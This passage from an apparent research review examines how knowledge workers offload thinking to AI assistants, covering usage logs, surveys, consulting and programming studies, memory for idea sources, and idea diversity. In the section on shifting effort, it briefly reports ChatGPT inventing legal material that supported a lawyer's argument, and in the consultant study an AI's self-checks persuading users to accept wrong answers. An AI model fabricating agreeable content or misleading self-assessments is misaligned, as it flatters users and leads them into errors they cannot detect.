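Labels can also hide early-stage tasks, because one prompt can hand over several stages at once. Suppose the analyst uploads the seven documents and types, "Write a two-page brief recommending whether to charge drivers." The assistant has to weigh the sources, choose the options, decide on a structure and write the text. A classifier that must pick one label would probably choose "content generation", so the log would not record any ideation or synthesis. A request for alternatives to a flat charge could end up under "information inquiry". Researchers have observed programmers skipping ideation when they work with AI, but it would be hard to tell from a log whether a programmer had skipped it or had planned everything beforehand.

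Copilot users could easily hand over more early-stage work in content-generation prompts than in prompts labelled ideation and planning. Content generation made up between 7% and 16% of prompts, depending on the occupation. In a group where it is 11%, if a quarter of those prompts also left the ideas and structure to the assistant, they would make up almost 3% of all prompts, compared with the 1% labelled ideation and planning. The quarter is an invented figure, and the true one could be much higher or lower. The 1% may also overstate brainstorming, since the label includes planning.

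Microsoft's results depend heavily on how conversations are labeled. In a second analysis, Counts and colleagues used the classifier to label every work activity in 105,000 conversations from almost the same week. Conversations averaged 1.7 activities that users were trying to do and 3.3 that Copilot did for them. Editing documents was still the most common specific activity, at 22% of user goals. But when the researchers grouped activities into broader types, making decisions and solving problems was among the most common, and together with getting information it made up more than a quarter of user goals. The first analysis had no main label for decisions, so someone who saw only its results could conclude that people use Copilot mainly to find information and edit text, and would miss how often they bring it a decision.

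### What the logs leave out

Usage logs contain only what people type, so even a perfect classifier would miss any earlier work they don't mention. Suppose two analysts ask for alternatives to a flat congestion charge, one after spending the morning writing a list and wanting to know what is missing, the other before opening the documents. Their prompts are identical, so they get the same label, although only the second analyst has handed over the first attempt at the problem. If Su and colleagues are right that the harm comes from delegating before forming a position of one's own, this difference matters most.

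An analyst who pastes their own outline into a prompt has evidently done some work first. Two-thirds of ChatGPT writing requests ask it to modify existing text, which is mildly reassuring for the same reason, but that text may have come from a colleague or another chatbot. The logs also don't record whether the analyst then adopts the assistant's list unchanged or throws most of it away.

Usage logs don't record why someone asked for help. In laboratory experiments people offload more as a task gets harder, but office workers may also hand over an outline because they find outlining dull, have a deadline in an hour, or have a manager who told them to use the tool. According to Gallup, in organisations that have adopted AI, employees who strongly agree that their manager supports its use are 1.7 times as likely as others to use it a few times a week or more. This doesn't prove that encouragement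 causes use, since managers may be keenest on AI where it suits the work, but it is a reason to doubt that difficulty explains everything.

Researchers have to ask people how hard they were thinking. In a Gallup report from November 2026, frequent users said they had spent less time searching and writing since they began using AI at work, but most reported no change in mental effort (Kemp, 2026, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*).

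## Surveys and interviews: how much thinking workers say they hand over

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers for *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*. Participants mostly said that thinking took less effort with AI, a very different answer from Gallup's. Gallup asked how people's work had changed, while Lee and colleagues asked about particular tasks people had done with AI. Someone who uses an assistant for an hour a day could find that hour much easier and still go home just as tired, especially if other work fills the time saved.

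### The survey of 319 knowledge workers

Lee and colleagues, from Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon University, recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid research volunteers. All of them used AI at work at least once a week, so the survey left out people who had tried it and found it not useful enough to keep using. About 72% were under 35. Each participant described three real tasks, where possible one that involved making something, one finding or working with information, and one getting advice. After discarding vague and duplicate answers, the researchers had 936 examples.

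For each example, participants said whether AI had changed the effort that six kinds of thinking took. The six come from a taxonomy of learning objectives by the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom and co-authors. Participants could skip any that were irrelevant to the task.

| Kind of thinking | What it covers | Less effort with AI | About the same | More effort with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
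| Knowledge | Recalling facts and ideas | 72% | 24% | 4% |
| Comprehension | Organising and summarising ideas | 79% | 16% | 5% |
| Application | Using knowledge to solve a new problem | 69% | 26% | 5% |
| Analysis | Breaking information into parts and relating them | 72% | 24% | 4% |
| Synthesis | Putting parts together into a whole | 76% | 19% | 5% |
| Evaluation | Judging ideas and checking quality | 55% | 29% | 16% |

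In about a third of the examples that involved synthesis, participants chose the strongest answer, "much less effort". But synthesis in Bloom's sense is much broader than combining sources that may conflict. When participants explained why synthesis had become easier, 129 of the 319 mentioned that AI automated making things such as documents, emails and code. The 76% is therefore weak evidence of how hard people find it to reconcile a retailers' survey with a traffic evaluation. Some of that work would fall under comprehension or analysis. The survey also had no separate ratings for generating ideas or outlining.

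Participants also said they had thought critically in 59% of the examples. Their written answers suggest why they sometimes didn't. Eighty-three people mentioned trusting or relying on the AI, 55 thought the task was trivial, and 44 lacked time. A sales representative with a daily quota used AI to save time and had little time left to think about the results. Someone who wrote marketing pages left the checking to another part of the team. These reasons would apply even to people who were able to think critically but didn't on a particular day.

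Lee and colleagues list four possible explanations when workers report less effort. The workers may have done the same thinking with support, passed some of it to the AI, or thought less. Or they may have confused an easier task with easier critical thinking. Some participants did this, often when they were happy with the AI's answer.

None of these is a loss of ability. Lee and colleagues did not test anyone's unaided performance, and they questioned each person only once. Their warning about "diminished skill for independent problem-solving" may prove correct, but it rests on older research into how skills fade without practice, and their survey can't confirm or refute it.

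### Confidence in the AI and in oneself

For each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the AI could do it and that they could do it themselves. Lee and colleagues then estimated how each rating related to whether people said they had thought critically, while allowing for the other rating, the type of task and characteristics such as age and occupation. The coefficient was −0.69 for confidence in the AI and +0.26 for confidence in oneself. These are changes in log odds, so the odds of critical thinking change by the following factors for each extra point of confidence:

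$$e^{-0.69} \approx 0.50 \qquad\qquad e^{0.26} \approx 1.30$$

Suppose a worker has a 59% chance of reporting critical thinking on a task. The statistical model predicts a chance of about 42% if the worker has one more point of confidence in the AI, or about 65% if they have one more point of self-confidence instead. The evidence for the self-confidence result is noticeably weaker, though it was statistically significant by the researchers' test.

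People with more confidence in the AI reported a larger drop in the effort that synthesis took. Self-confidence made no detectable difference to the effort of synthesis, and self-confident workers reported relatively more effort only for application and evaluation.

Lee and colleagues say that their analysis does not establish causes. Trust in the AI could make people think less, but thinking less could also keep their trust high, because people who rarely look closely at an AI's answers rarely find its mistakes. The nature of the task could also explain both. Making a paragraph sound more professional requires little critical thought, and workers have good reason to trust an AI with it. One participant explained that the task was simple and that critical thinking hadn't felt relevant. The analysis distinguished only three broad types of task and did not measure difficulty.

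### Whether the effort moved or disappeared

Lee and colleagues conclude from participants' written explanations that AI moves effort from gathering information to verifying it, from solving problems to fitting the AI's answer into the work, and from doing the task to what they call stewardship, which means directing the AI while remaining responsible for the result. In the explanations, 111 people described finding information with less effort, and 56 described extra effort because the AI might be wrong. One lawyer had to check the laws ChatGPT cited because it tended to invent material that supported the lawyer's argument.

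Some workers clearly did swap one kind of effort for another, but the ratings suggest that a lot of effort went away. If people had moved it all into checking, they should have rated evaluation as harder with AI, but they did so in only 16% of examples and rated it as easier in 55%. That could be good news if the AI gave them feedback they would otherwise have had to get from a colleague, as some participants reported. It could also mean that they checked too little, since a participant who accepted a made-up reference without noticing would have reported very little effort.

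### Correlations with critical thinking

In Gerlich's study of 666 people, heavier AI users scored lower on critical thinking. Gerlich argued that offloading explains the link, because people who used AI more offloaded more, and people who offloaded more scored lower. This argument relies on mediation analysis, which assumes the order of cause and effect. A survey taken at a single time could produce the same correlations if people who find critical thinking difficult turn to AI for help.

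Laboratory studies of reminders make this reverse explanation plausible, since less confident people set more reminders regardless of their actual ability. Socioeconomic status may also matter. *A Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) notes that it often influences both how people use technology and how they score on cognitive measures, and calls for studies that follow people over time, particularly adults and professionals.

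*Not all cognitive offloading is equal* distinguishes dependent from autonomous offloading to AI. According to *Family-school autonomy support for children's responsible use of generative artificial intelligence*, people offload dependently when they delegate the core thinking, and autonomously when they use the AI as a support and keep control of the reasoning. It describes a study that questioned 589 university students and early-career knowledge workers in three waves. Dependent offloading was associated with lower motivation and worse perceived effects on participants' thinking, while autonomous offloading was associated with higher motivation and better perceived effects. The immediate benefits were about the same, so a young analyst might not notice early on that one habit was worse. Repeated questioning helps to establish what came first, but participants were judging their own thinking,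 and some other difference between them could explain both how they offloaded and how they judged the effects.

### The study of 1,923 workers

In April 2026 the journal *Technology, Mind, and Behavior* published Sarah Baldeo's study of 1,923 working adults in North America. Its title refers to "executive function attenuation", a weakening of the abilities people use to plan, stay focused and control their behaviour. Baldeo is also chief executive of ID Quotient Advisory Group (2026), which presented the study as good news in a press release, denying that the findings support claims of cognitive decline and describing AI as a potentially "extraordinary cognitive tool". AfroTech emphasised the negative finding in its headline, *Study Finds More Reliance on GenAI Is Linked to Lower Confidence*.

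Participants used AI systems of their choice on ten simulated work tasks, which included prioritising projects, planning with incomplete information and interpreting ambiguous data. Those who changed, challenged or rejected the AI's suggestions reported more confidence in their own reasoning and a stronger sense of authorship than those who accepted them with little revision. The paper's title and press release make stronger claims than a sentence AfroTech quotes from the paper, according to which "perceived autonomy and authorship" may depend more on how people oversee the AI than on whether they use it.

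This finding is about how people felt, so it can't show whether anyone's executive function had weakened. The press release also quotes Baldeo as saying that active users were more confident "because of tool usage", which goes too far, since confident people may be more willing to overrule a chatbot. In what appears to be an account of the same study, Observatorio Global UDLAP reports that senior workers overrode the AI more often and were more confident, but experience could easily explain both.

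In another widely reported result, 58% of participants agreed that "AI did most of the thinking". This high figure may partly reflect the sample, since Baldeo recruited through LinkedIn, online forums and professional networks to reach people who already used AI in their daily work. The tasks were also invented, and people may be more willing to let a chatbot plan an imaginary project than one their manager will ask about. Observatorio Global UDLAP adds that participants handed over their thinking most readily in complex planning and sequencing tasks, which are fairly close to the early stages of a policy brief.

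### Interviews with workers

Interviews can help explain how people who mean to check an AI's work fail to do so. Xu, Xue and Tarafdar (2026), in *Cognitive Offloading in Human-GenAI Collaboration*, interviewed 45 working professionals at a US public university. They propose that people who offload more come to accept the AI's output uncritically and become less engaged. In their account, these people then do less to compensate for the AI's errors, so hallucinations (invented facts stated as true) are more likely to survive into the finished work.

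This seems to conflict with Lee and colleagues' account, in which workers put new effort into verification. Both accounts could be accurate, for different people or for the same person on different days. A lawyer whom ChatGPT has already misled will probably check the next citation, while someone who has received fifty good summaries may not open the documents behind the next one. Xu and colleagues present their model as initial and published it in a conference format for emerging research, and we can't tell from 45 interviews how common the pattern is.

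Other workers describe their situation more positively. *Generative AI and Changes to Knowledge Work* combines interviews with experts and a survey of AI users in programming, science and coaching. Its results contradict the expectation that human expertise is becoming less important. The participants' views deserve some weight because they know their jobs well, but they may be reluctant to tell a researcher that their expertise no longer matters. Expertise could also remain important while people get less practice at it.

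### What 244 consultants did with the AI

The logs in a study of consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) are more direct evidence, because they record what people handed over. Steven Randazzo and co-authors reported the study in a working paper, *Cyborgs, Centaurs and Self-Automators*. Four of the team summarise it in Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues (2026), *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?*

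Walsh's *3 ways to use AI* describes a study with a task similar to the transport analyst's. 244 junior associates and consultants received interview notes and business data about a fictional company's three brands, and had to recommend one for investment in a memo to the chief executive. They could use a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4 however they liked. The researchers recorded nearly 5,000 exchanges with the tool, interviewed the consultants afterwards, and sorted them into three groups.

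The largest group, 60%, worked with the AI throughout, breaking the problem into steps, questioning its answers and adding data. The researchers call them cyborgs. The centaurs, 14%, decided for themselves what to do and how, and used the AI for specific jobs. One asked how to calculate a market's growth rate, then did the calculation in Excel. The remaining 27% were self-automators, who typically put all the data into one or two prompts and used what came back. (The percentages add up to 101 because of rounding.)

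According to *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, 44% of the self-automators accepted the AI's output unchanged, and the others made superficial edits. So about 12% of all the consultants, or roughly 29 people, submitted the AI's work untouched.

Centaurs recommended the correct brand most often, and self-automators wrote the least persuasive memos. Some cyborgs asked the AI to check its own work, and its replies persuaded them to accept a wrong answer. These results don't show that any consultant could do better by working like a centaur, because the consultants chose their own methods, only about 34 were centaurs, and good analysts may have felt less need for the AI. Candelon and colleagues nevertheless advise companies to encourage centaur behaviour for high-stakes decisions.

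Their claims about skill are weaker still. They say that centaurs deepened their knowledge of the business, cyborgs learned to work with AI, and self-automators learned neither. But they describe no test of these skills before or after the task, and one assignment leaves little time to gain or lose expertise. Even if they are right about self-automators, the claim is that these workers missed a chance to learn, not that they lost skills they already had.

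Nobody in the study let the AI decide what to do and then did the work themselves. Candelon and colleagues infer that people who give up control over what to work on also tend to give up control over how to do it. I expect exceptions in writing, because it is easy to ask for an outline and fill it in by hand, and because the consultants' assignment had already fixed the form of the final product.

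The 27% may not apply to ordinary offices. Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, told Walsh it is probably too low, because the consultants were diligent and knew that researchers were watching. But no real client was going to question them about the memo, which may have raised the share. GPT-4 also dates from 2023, and people have better reasons to delegate a whole task to today's far stronger models, so I suspect the share is higher now.

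### Forgetting whose idea it was

People can report what they handed over only if they remember it. Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Memory Gap*, tested this memory in 184 adults in the US and the UK. Participants gave five ideas, each one to three words long, for each of eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic pollution in the oceans. They came up with the ideas themselves for half of the problems and copied them from a chatbot for the other half. They then produced a sentence explaining each idea, either alone or with the chatbot. About a week later, they saw the sentences again and said where each idea and each sentence had come from.

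| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea's source |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92% |
| Participant | AI | 64% |
| AI | AI | 79% |
| AI | Participant | 38% |

Guessing would have scored about 50%. People did worse than that in the last row, where they claimed roughly 62% of the AI's ideas as their own. They seem to have judged whose idea it was partly by who had written the sentence about it. This was a reasonable clue, since the researchers showed them only the sentence. An analyst who takes a list of options from an assistant and writes the brief in their own words is in much the same position.

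Mistakes in the two directions partly cancelled out. Each of the four combinations was equally common, so half of the ideas were really the participants' own. From the percentages in the table, we can estimate the share they would have claimed:

$$\frac{92.4 + 64.0 + 20.7 + 62.3}{4} \approx 60\%$$

If a survey had asked these people what share of the ideas were theirs, their answers would have been off by only about ten percentage points, even though they misattributed about a third of the individual ideas. The size of the error depends on how people divide the work with the AI. At the same error rates, someone who got every idea from the AI and wrote them all up alone would claim about 62% of the ideas as their own. People who get their ideas from the AI but do the writing themselves may therefore give the least accurate reports.

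Participants also overestimated the accuracy of their memories, by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences. The experiment probably made the task harder than it would be at work. People produced 40 ideas in one sitting, switching between using the chatbot and working without it, and few of them are likely to have cared much about the results. An analyst at work has only one brief to remember and can reread the chat.

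### Misjudging one's own share

In *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026) measured how much users and the AI each contributed in 638 chats about programming, data analysis, writing and planning. They used a language model to split each goal into small requirements, such as "include a rest stop after lunch" in a travel plan, and to trace who had introduced or influenced each one. The AI made 11% to 26% of the contributions that shaped the goal, depending on the type of task, and did nearly all of the work of carrying it out.

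The AI had more influence over details. It introduced about a third of the specific requirements in chats about academic writing and nearly half in chats about data analysis. It also influenced requirements that users introduced themselves, most often by producing something they then wanted to change. For example, the transport analyst might notice that an AI outline ignores disabled drivers and ask for a section on exemptions. The request would be the analyst's own, but the analyst might never have thought of it without the outline.

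*Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) cites the 11–26% as a sign that users overestimate their own contributions. The logs contain no record of what users believed, so they can't show this. Kim and colleagues did ask about beliefs in a separate study. Ten frequent AI users planned trips with a chatbot, rated the contributions on a five-point scale, and rated them again after seeing an analysis of the chat.

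On average, the participants lowered their rating of their own share of the execution by 1.8 points. For goal-shaping, they raised their own share by only 0.2 and lowered the AI's by 0.4. So they had overestimated how much of the work they did but not, on average, how much they set the direction. Some individuals raised their own goal-shaping rating and others lowered it. One agreed with the final plan but "didn't necessarily make the micro decisions". These results are only suggestive, because there were ten participants and the tool's scores, which were on the screen, may have influenced the second rating.

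How much people hand over may depend heavily on how vaguely they ask. Kim and colleagues ran simulations in which one AI model played the user and another played the assistant. The assistant introduced 31% of the requirements in the ordinary version and 70% when the simulated user could give only broad hints about the desired result. Real users may behave differently, but someone who types "write something on the congestion charge" leaves many decisions open, perhaps without thinking of them as decisions.

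### Confidence after using AI

People may also misjudge how good the result is. *PsyPost's High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes the puzzle experiments behind the term "cognitive surrender". People answered about 46% of the puzzles correctly on their own, 71% with a chatbot that gave correct advice, and about 31% with one that gave wrong advice. Access to the chatbot made people more confident in their answers even when its advice was wrong.

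Baldeo, by contrast, linked heavy reliance on AI with lower confidence. The two results are compatible, because the puzzle-solvers rated their confidence in an answer, while Baldeo's participants rated their confidence in their own reasoning. An analyst could feel sure that an AI-written recommendation is right but doubt that they could have produced it alone. The puzzles had correct answers, so the researchers could see when confidence was misplaced, but an error in a brief, such as giving too little weight to the retailers' survey, may never be noticed.

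Even workers' ratings of how helpful an AI tool was can be misleading. In an experiment by Kewenig and colleagues, workers rated one version of an AI writing tool as less helpful, although they wrote better briefs with it.

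## Laboratory experiments on generating ideas

People often misremember where an idea came from, so some researchers observe them at work or compare what they produce with and without an AI assistant. These experiments provide evidence on whether people think less when an assistant supplies ideas, whether the ideas get better, and whether different people's ideas become more alike. These claims are often conflated, but each could be true without the others.

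### How programmers looked for ideas

Saghi, Huang and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance*, watched 20 student programmers work on four tasks each. They did two with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant running on GPT-4.1, and two without any outside help, including web search. In each pair, one task was an algorithmic puzzle with a limit on time or memory, and the other was more open-ended, such as designing a calendar that handles clashing appointments. Participants thought aloud, and the researchers used the recordings to divide their work into preparing, generating ideas, writing code and checking it.

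Of these stages, only idea generation differed significantly. Programmers did it less often and for less time with the assistant, and two of the 20 did none at all. Four pasted in the task description to hand over the whole problem, while others asked the assistant to compare approaches or help narrow down their own. Participants spent about 20% less time on the assisted tasks overall, but they didn't use the time saved to look for more ideas. One said they knew that "I could just stop thinking at any moment".

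The researchers also counted "creative moments", sudden insights such as realising which algorithm would work. They asked participants about these in a pop-up every five minutes, and kept only those that both they and the participant had noticed. Participants had fewer creative moments with the assistant, and the number varied a lot depending on how they used it.

| Way of working | Who did what | People | Creative moments | Per person |
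|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implementer | The person found the idea, and the assistant wrote the code | 8 | 49 | 6.1 |
| Verifier | The person found the idea and wrote the code, and the assistant helped test and debug it | 4 | At least 16 | At least 4 |
| Brainstormer | The assistant found the idea and wrote the code, and the person checked it | 3 | 4 | 1.3 |
| Copilot | The person relied on the assistant at every stage | 5 | 7 | 1.4 |

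Twelve of the 20 participants kept idea generation for themselves, and they had most of the insights. But participants chose how to work, and they were more likely to rely on the assistant throughout when they were struggling. Saghi and colleagues therefore present the link between generating ideas oneself and having insights as a hypothesis for future experiments. Having an insight also differs from producing a good answer. With the assistant, 32 of 40 solutions were fully correct, compared with 18 of 40 without it.

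The researchers recruited a small sample, partly by word of mouth. The tasks were short, and the ban on web searches made working without the assistant harder than usual. GPT-4.1 is also well behind current models. A newer assistant would probably solve more of the problems outright, which would give programmers even less reason to look for their own ideas.

### Fewer ideas of one's own

*Brainstorming with a Generative Language Model* (2025) describes an experiment closer to brainstorming in an office. Seventy-five students, nearly all from an informatics department, had ten minutes to think of ways to reduce food waste. About half worked alone. The others could press a button to see three ideas from GPT-3.5 and copy any they liked into their own list.

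People with the suggestion button came up with a median of four ideas of their own, compared with five for people working alone, and those who pressed it more often had fewer. But they also had to read and judge the suggestions, and one participant called the session "less Brainstorming, more likely a reading task". The two groups gave similar answers on a standard questionnaire about how demanding a task feels. Many of these participants seem to have replaced some of the effort of generating ideas with the effort of evaluating them, rather than doing less to save mental resources, which some researchers call "smart loafing".

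Both results are shaky because the experiment was small. The researchers warn that it could not reliably detect a difference as small as the one they found in people's own ideas. It could also have missed a moderate difference in mental effort.

Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, used completion time as a rough measure of effort. Participants wrote very short stories or proposed explanations for strange events, such as the stars disappearing one by one. People who edited an AI's draft finished sooner than people working alone. People who came up with the ideas and wrote the draft themselves, using the AI only to finish it, took about as long as people without AI.

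These studies give fairly good evidence that people do less of the idea generation themselves when an assistant will do it. They give much weaker evidence that people think less overall, because judging the assistant's ideas also takes thought.

### Whether the ideas get better

Researchers usually measure the quality of ideas by having people rate them without knowing where they came from. In the food-waste experiment, five judges scored novelty and usefulness from 1 to 7. Averaging over a whole list would penalise people who wrote down many ideas, including weak ones, so the judges rated only the four ideas each participant had picked as their best. Three of the judges had co-written the paper, though they didn't know which group an idea came from.

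The lists that people made with the AI were better on every measure. They contained a median of seven ideas instead of five and covered five categories of solution instead of three. Their best ideas also scored higher for novelty (3.4 against 2.9 on average) and for usefulness (a median of 4.9 against 4.4).

However, the ideas that people in the AI group came up with on their own were no more novel or useful than those of people working alone. The improvement came from ideas they had copied from the AI, which the judges rated above the human ones. Several participants said the AI's suggestions had inspired them, but those who reported more inspiration did not produce more or better ideas of their own. They may have been describing how good it felt to see the list grow.

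In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) took 200 ideas for products costing under $50 that MBA students had proposed in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and had GPT-4 produce 200 more. College-age Americans then rated how likely they would be to buy each product, a measure from market research, on a scale from 0% ("definitely would not purchase") to 100%. The students' ideas averaged 40%. GPT-4's averaged 46%, or 49% when its prompt included examples of successful ideas. Of the 40 highest-rated ideas, 35 came from GPT-4.

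The researchers also had GPT-4 rewrite the students' ideas in its own style, to check whether its advantage came from writing better sales pitches, and the ratings barely changed. A separate group of raters found GPT-4's ideas slightly less novel than the students'. The study is good evidence that GPT-4 could produce appealing product ideas, but it compares an AI alone with people alone. The results may differ when people work with an AI, because they may ignore its best suggestions or improve its worst.

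Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, asked 644 people to write metaphors for experiences such as sitting through a boring class. Some worked alone, while others first saw five suggestions from GPT-4o. Raters scored the metaphors from 0 to 100. The suggestions raised scores for aptness and clarity by between three and four points. They also raised scores for novelty and surprise by about five points among native English speakers, but had no detectable effect on those scores among other writers.

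The suggestions also helped weak metaphors more than strong ones. Among native speakers, novelty and surprise rose by 7.5 points near the bottom of the range and by 4.5 near the top. Among non-native speakers, only the weakest metaphors improved. This pattern would suit a manager who worries about poor briefs more than a company looking for one outstanding product.

The benefits also look smaller if the alternative is a colleague. In *Two-Player Alternate Uses Test* (2026), people who worked with GPT-4 to think of unusual uses for an object were statistically equivalent in originality to people who worked with another person. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024), Ashkinaze and colleagues found that seeing AI-generated examples did not change how creative people's ideas were on average.

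There is therefore good evidence that a person with an AI ends up with better-rated ideas than a person alone, at least when the AI's own ideas count. The gap is probably larger with current models than it was with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. There is little evidence that an AI helps people have better ideas of their own. Ratings by strangers are also a limited guide to quality at work. An option for the transport analyst's brief might sound novel and useful to a rater who doesn't know that it would be illegal, or that the city tried it ten years ago.

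### Measuring how alike ideas are

Researchers usually compare ideas by converting each one into an embedding, a long list of numbers that a computer model produces from a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists, pictured as arrows, point in the same direction. It is 1 for arrows that point the same way and close to 0 for unrelated texts.

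Terwiesch and colleagues illustrate similarity with an adjustable book holder, a laptop riser, and a strap for attaching a water bottle to a backpack. Their embeddings had 512 numbers each, but two invented numbers per idea are enough to show the calculation:

| Idea | Invented embedding |
|---|---|
| Book holder | (1, 0) |
| Laptop riser | (0.96, 0.28) |
| Bottle strap | (0, 1) |

These arrows all have a length of 1, so the similarity of two ideas is the product of their first numbers plus the product of their second numbers. For the book holder and the laptop riser, this is

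$$1 \times 0.96 + 0 \times 0.28 = 0.96$$

The similarity is 0 between the book holder and the strap, and 0.28 between the laptop riser and the strap. The average over the three pairs is about 0.41. If a phone stand at (0.8, 0.6) replaced the strap, the average would rise to 0.90. The phone stand might be a better product than the strap, so a change can improve a set of ideas while making it less varied.

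The average similarity was 0.22 among the students' ideas and 0.41 among those GPT-4 produced without examples. When the researchers had an AI reword all 400 ideas, 80% to 90% of the gap remained, so most of the extra similarity in GPT-4's ideas came from their content rather than their wording.

Scores from different studies aren't comparable, because they depend on the embedding model, the task and the exact method. Some researchers compare every pair of ideas, while others compare each idea with the average of the rest. The meaningful comparison is between groups within a study.

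### Evidence that ideas converge

Su and colleagues summarise three experiments from 2024 that shaped this debate. Doshi and Hauser found that access to AI-generated ideas led to better-rated short stories, particularly from less creative writers, but also made the stories more alike. Anderson and co-authors found that people using ChatGPT had more ideas, and more detailed ones, than people using a different creativity tool, but different users' ideas were harder to tell apart. When Padmakumar and He had people write argumentative essays with InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, the essays shared more vocabulary and key points.

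The metaphor experiment is a larger test, and Dong and Yakura registered their main comparisons in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a flattering result afterwards. A third group thought of their own metaphors and got AI help only with the sentence explaining them. Among native speakers, the average similarity was 0.42 for people working alone, 0.46 for people who saw AI metaphors, and 0.43 for people who got help only with the explanation. The increase for people who saw AI metaphors is statistically clear but modest, and the increase for those who got help only with the explanation could be due to chance.

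Non-native speakers working alone wrote more varied metaphors than native speakers, perhaps because they drew on images from other languages. When both groups saw the AI's metaphors, the difference was no longer detectable. A company that hires people from different backgrounds partly for the variety of their ideas may lose some of that benefit if it gives them all the same first suggestions.

The programming study found convergence only on algorithmic puzzles, where the average distance between solutions was 45% smaller with the assistant. It found no reliable difference on open-ended design tasks. The puzzle result is based on only two puzzles, because the others had too few comparable solutions. It may also overstate the change in ideas, since some people without the assistant submitted pseudocode or plain English instead of working code. The researchers chose an embedding model meant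 to be insensitive to such differences, but it may still have been partly affected by them. When they counted distinct ideas by hand, they found no significant difference.

It is also often fine for programmers to converge on a standard algorithm, since they gain nothing by avoiding a known method if it is the fastest. Variety matters more when nobody yet knows which answer is best, as is usual at the start of a policy brief.

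### When ideas stay varied

Some experiments suggest the opposite. Ashkinaze and colleagues found that high exposure to AI-generated examples made people's ideas more varied as a group. *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026) reports an advantage for groups that mixed people with AI agents based on Gemini 2.5. Groups that mixed two different AI models also benefited, but performed worse overall than groups that included people. In the food-waste experiment, people who used the AI covered more categories than people without it.

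The last of these results is compatible with the evidence for convergence, because it concerns the range of ideas in one person's list. If ten transport analysts each think of three different options for their own city, and an assistant then adds the same two options to every list, each analyst has considered a wider range, but the ten lists overlap more than before. The food-waste researchers didn't compare different people's lists.

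It probably also matters whether people read an AI's ideas or adopt them. Ashkinaze's participants saw AI ideas mixed with human ones and then had to write their own, so the AI's examples may have been just a few more starting points. Nguyen and colleagues found something similar when an AI supplied ideas and people did the writing. The resulting explanations for strange events were more varied than those of people working alone, though the stories were slightly less varied. Both the explanations and the stories were less varied when the roles were reversed and the AI wrote up people's ideas.

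This seems to contradict Dong and Yakura, who found that AI-supplied ideas reduced variety and AI help with the wording did not. The length of the texts may partly explain the difference. A metaphor is only a few words long, so a writer who accepts an AI's idea for one has accepted nearly the whole text, whereas a writer who turns an AI's idea into a story of several sentences still has many choices to make.

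The other part is what the researchers measured. Dong and Yakura's main analysis covered only the metaphors. When they included the explanations, responses from people who had received AI help with wording were also more alike than responses from people working alone, by at least as much as responses from people who had received AI metaphors. The help with wording had left their ideas varied but made the style of their explanations more similar. Nguyen and colleagues measured whole texts, so any shared style in the AI's writing would have made its versions look more alike, even if the ideas differed.

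The effect also depends on how many people use the AI. Let $x$ be the share of people who use it. If two answers are picked at random, both come from unaided people with probability $(1-x)^2$, both come from AI users with probability $x^2$, and there is one of each with probability $2x(1-x)$. Nguyen and colleagues use this to calculate the average difference between two answers:

$$D(x) = (1-x)^2 D_{\text{unaided}} + x^2 D_{\text{AI}} + 2x(1-x) D_{\text{between}}$$

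Suppose two unaided answers differ by 0.50 on average, two AI-assisted answers by 0.40, and an unaided and an AI-assisted answer by 0.60. The average difference across the group is then 0.50 when nobody uses the AI, about 0.53 when a third of people do, and 0.40 when everyone does. A group's ideas can therefore become more varied when some people start using AI, because their answers differ from the unaided ones, and then less varied as more people use it.

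In the experiment, variety generally fell as soon as AI use began to rise when all AI users had the same model and the AI wrote or finished the text. Variety was highest at partial use in several cases where the AI drew on five different models and a range of personas. The researchers simulated these levels of use by mixing answers from separate groups, so they didn't observe how ideas spread in a real organisation.

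There is good evidence that people's work becomes more alike when many of them take ideas or text from the same model. The evidence that merely seeing AI ideas has this effect is weak, and the best-known experiment on this found the opposite. It is unknown how much people's work converges in offices, where colleagues who read the same reports and attend the same meetings may already have had fairly similar ideas.

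### Newer models and different prompts

Newer models still often repeat the same idea. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. About 80% of the 750 answers compared time to a river. But time was among the 12 topics' least varied, and the remaining answers included many other comparisons.

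Schaeffer and colleagues also criticise how some earlier research measured repetition. A 2025 paper had treated similarity above 0.8 as a sign that models were converging. Schaeffer's group found that 20% to 32% of pairs of answers to the same prompt scored above that threshold even when the answers expressed different ideas. Two answers to one question naturally share a topic and much of their vocabulary, so a high score means little without human answers to the same question for comparison. The experiments on metaphors, stories and product ideas included human answers, so this criticism affects them less.

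Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, point out that AI ideas repeat the same needs and kinds of product across a hundred separate chats, even though a single list of ten can look inventive. Within one chat, a model's early ideas also restrict its later ones, much as people get stuck on their first thoughts.

Terwiesch and colleagues tested whether different models or prompts could make the ideas more varied. They scored diversity as 1 minus the average similarity between ideas, so higher scores mean more variety.

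| Source of 100 product ideas | Diversity |
|---|---|
| Students | 0.77 |
| Models from four companies, mixed together | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o, with random personas such as a nursing student who works nights | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o, solving problems that students had identified | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o, asked for 100 ideas at a time | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o, asked for one idea in each new chat | 0.45 |

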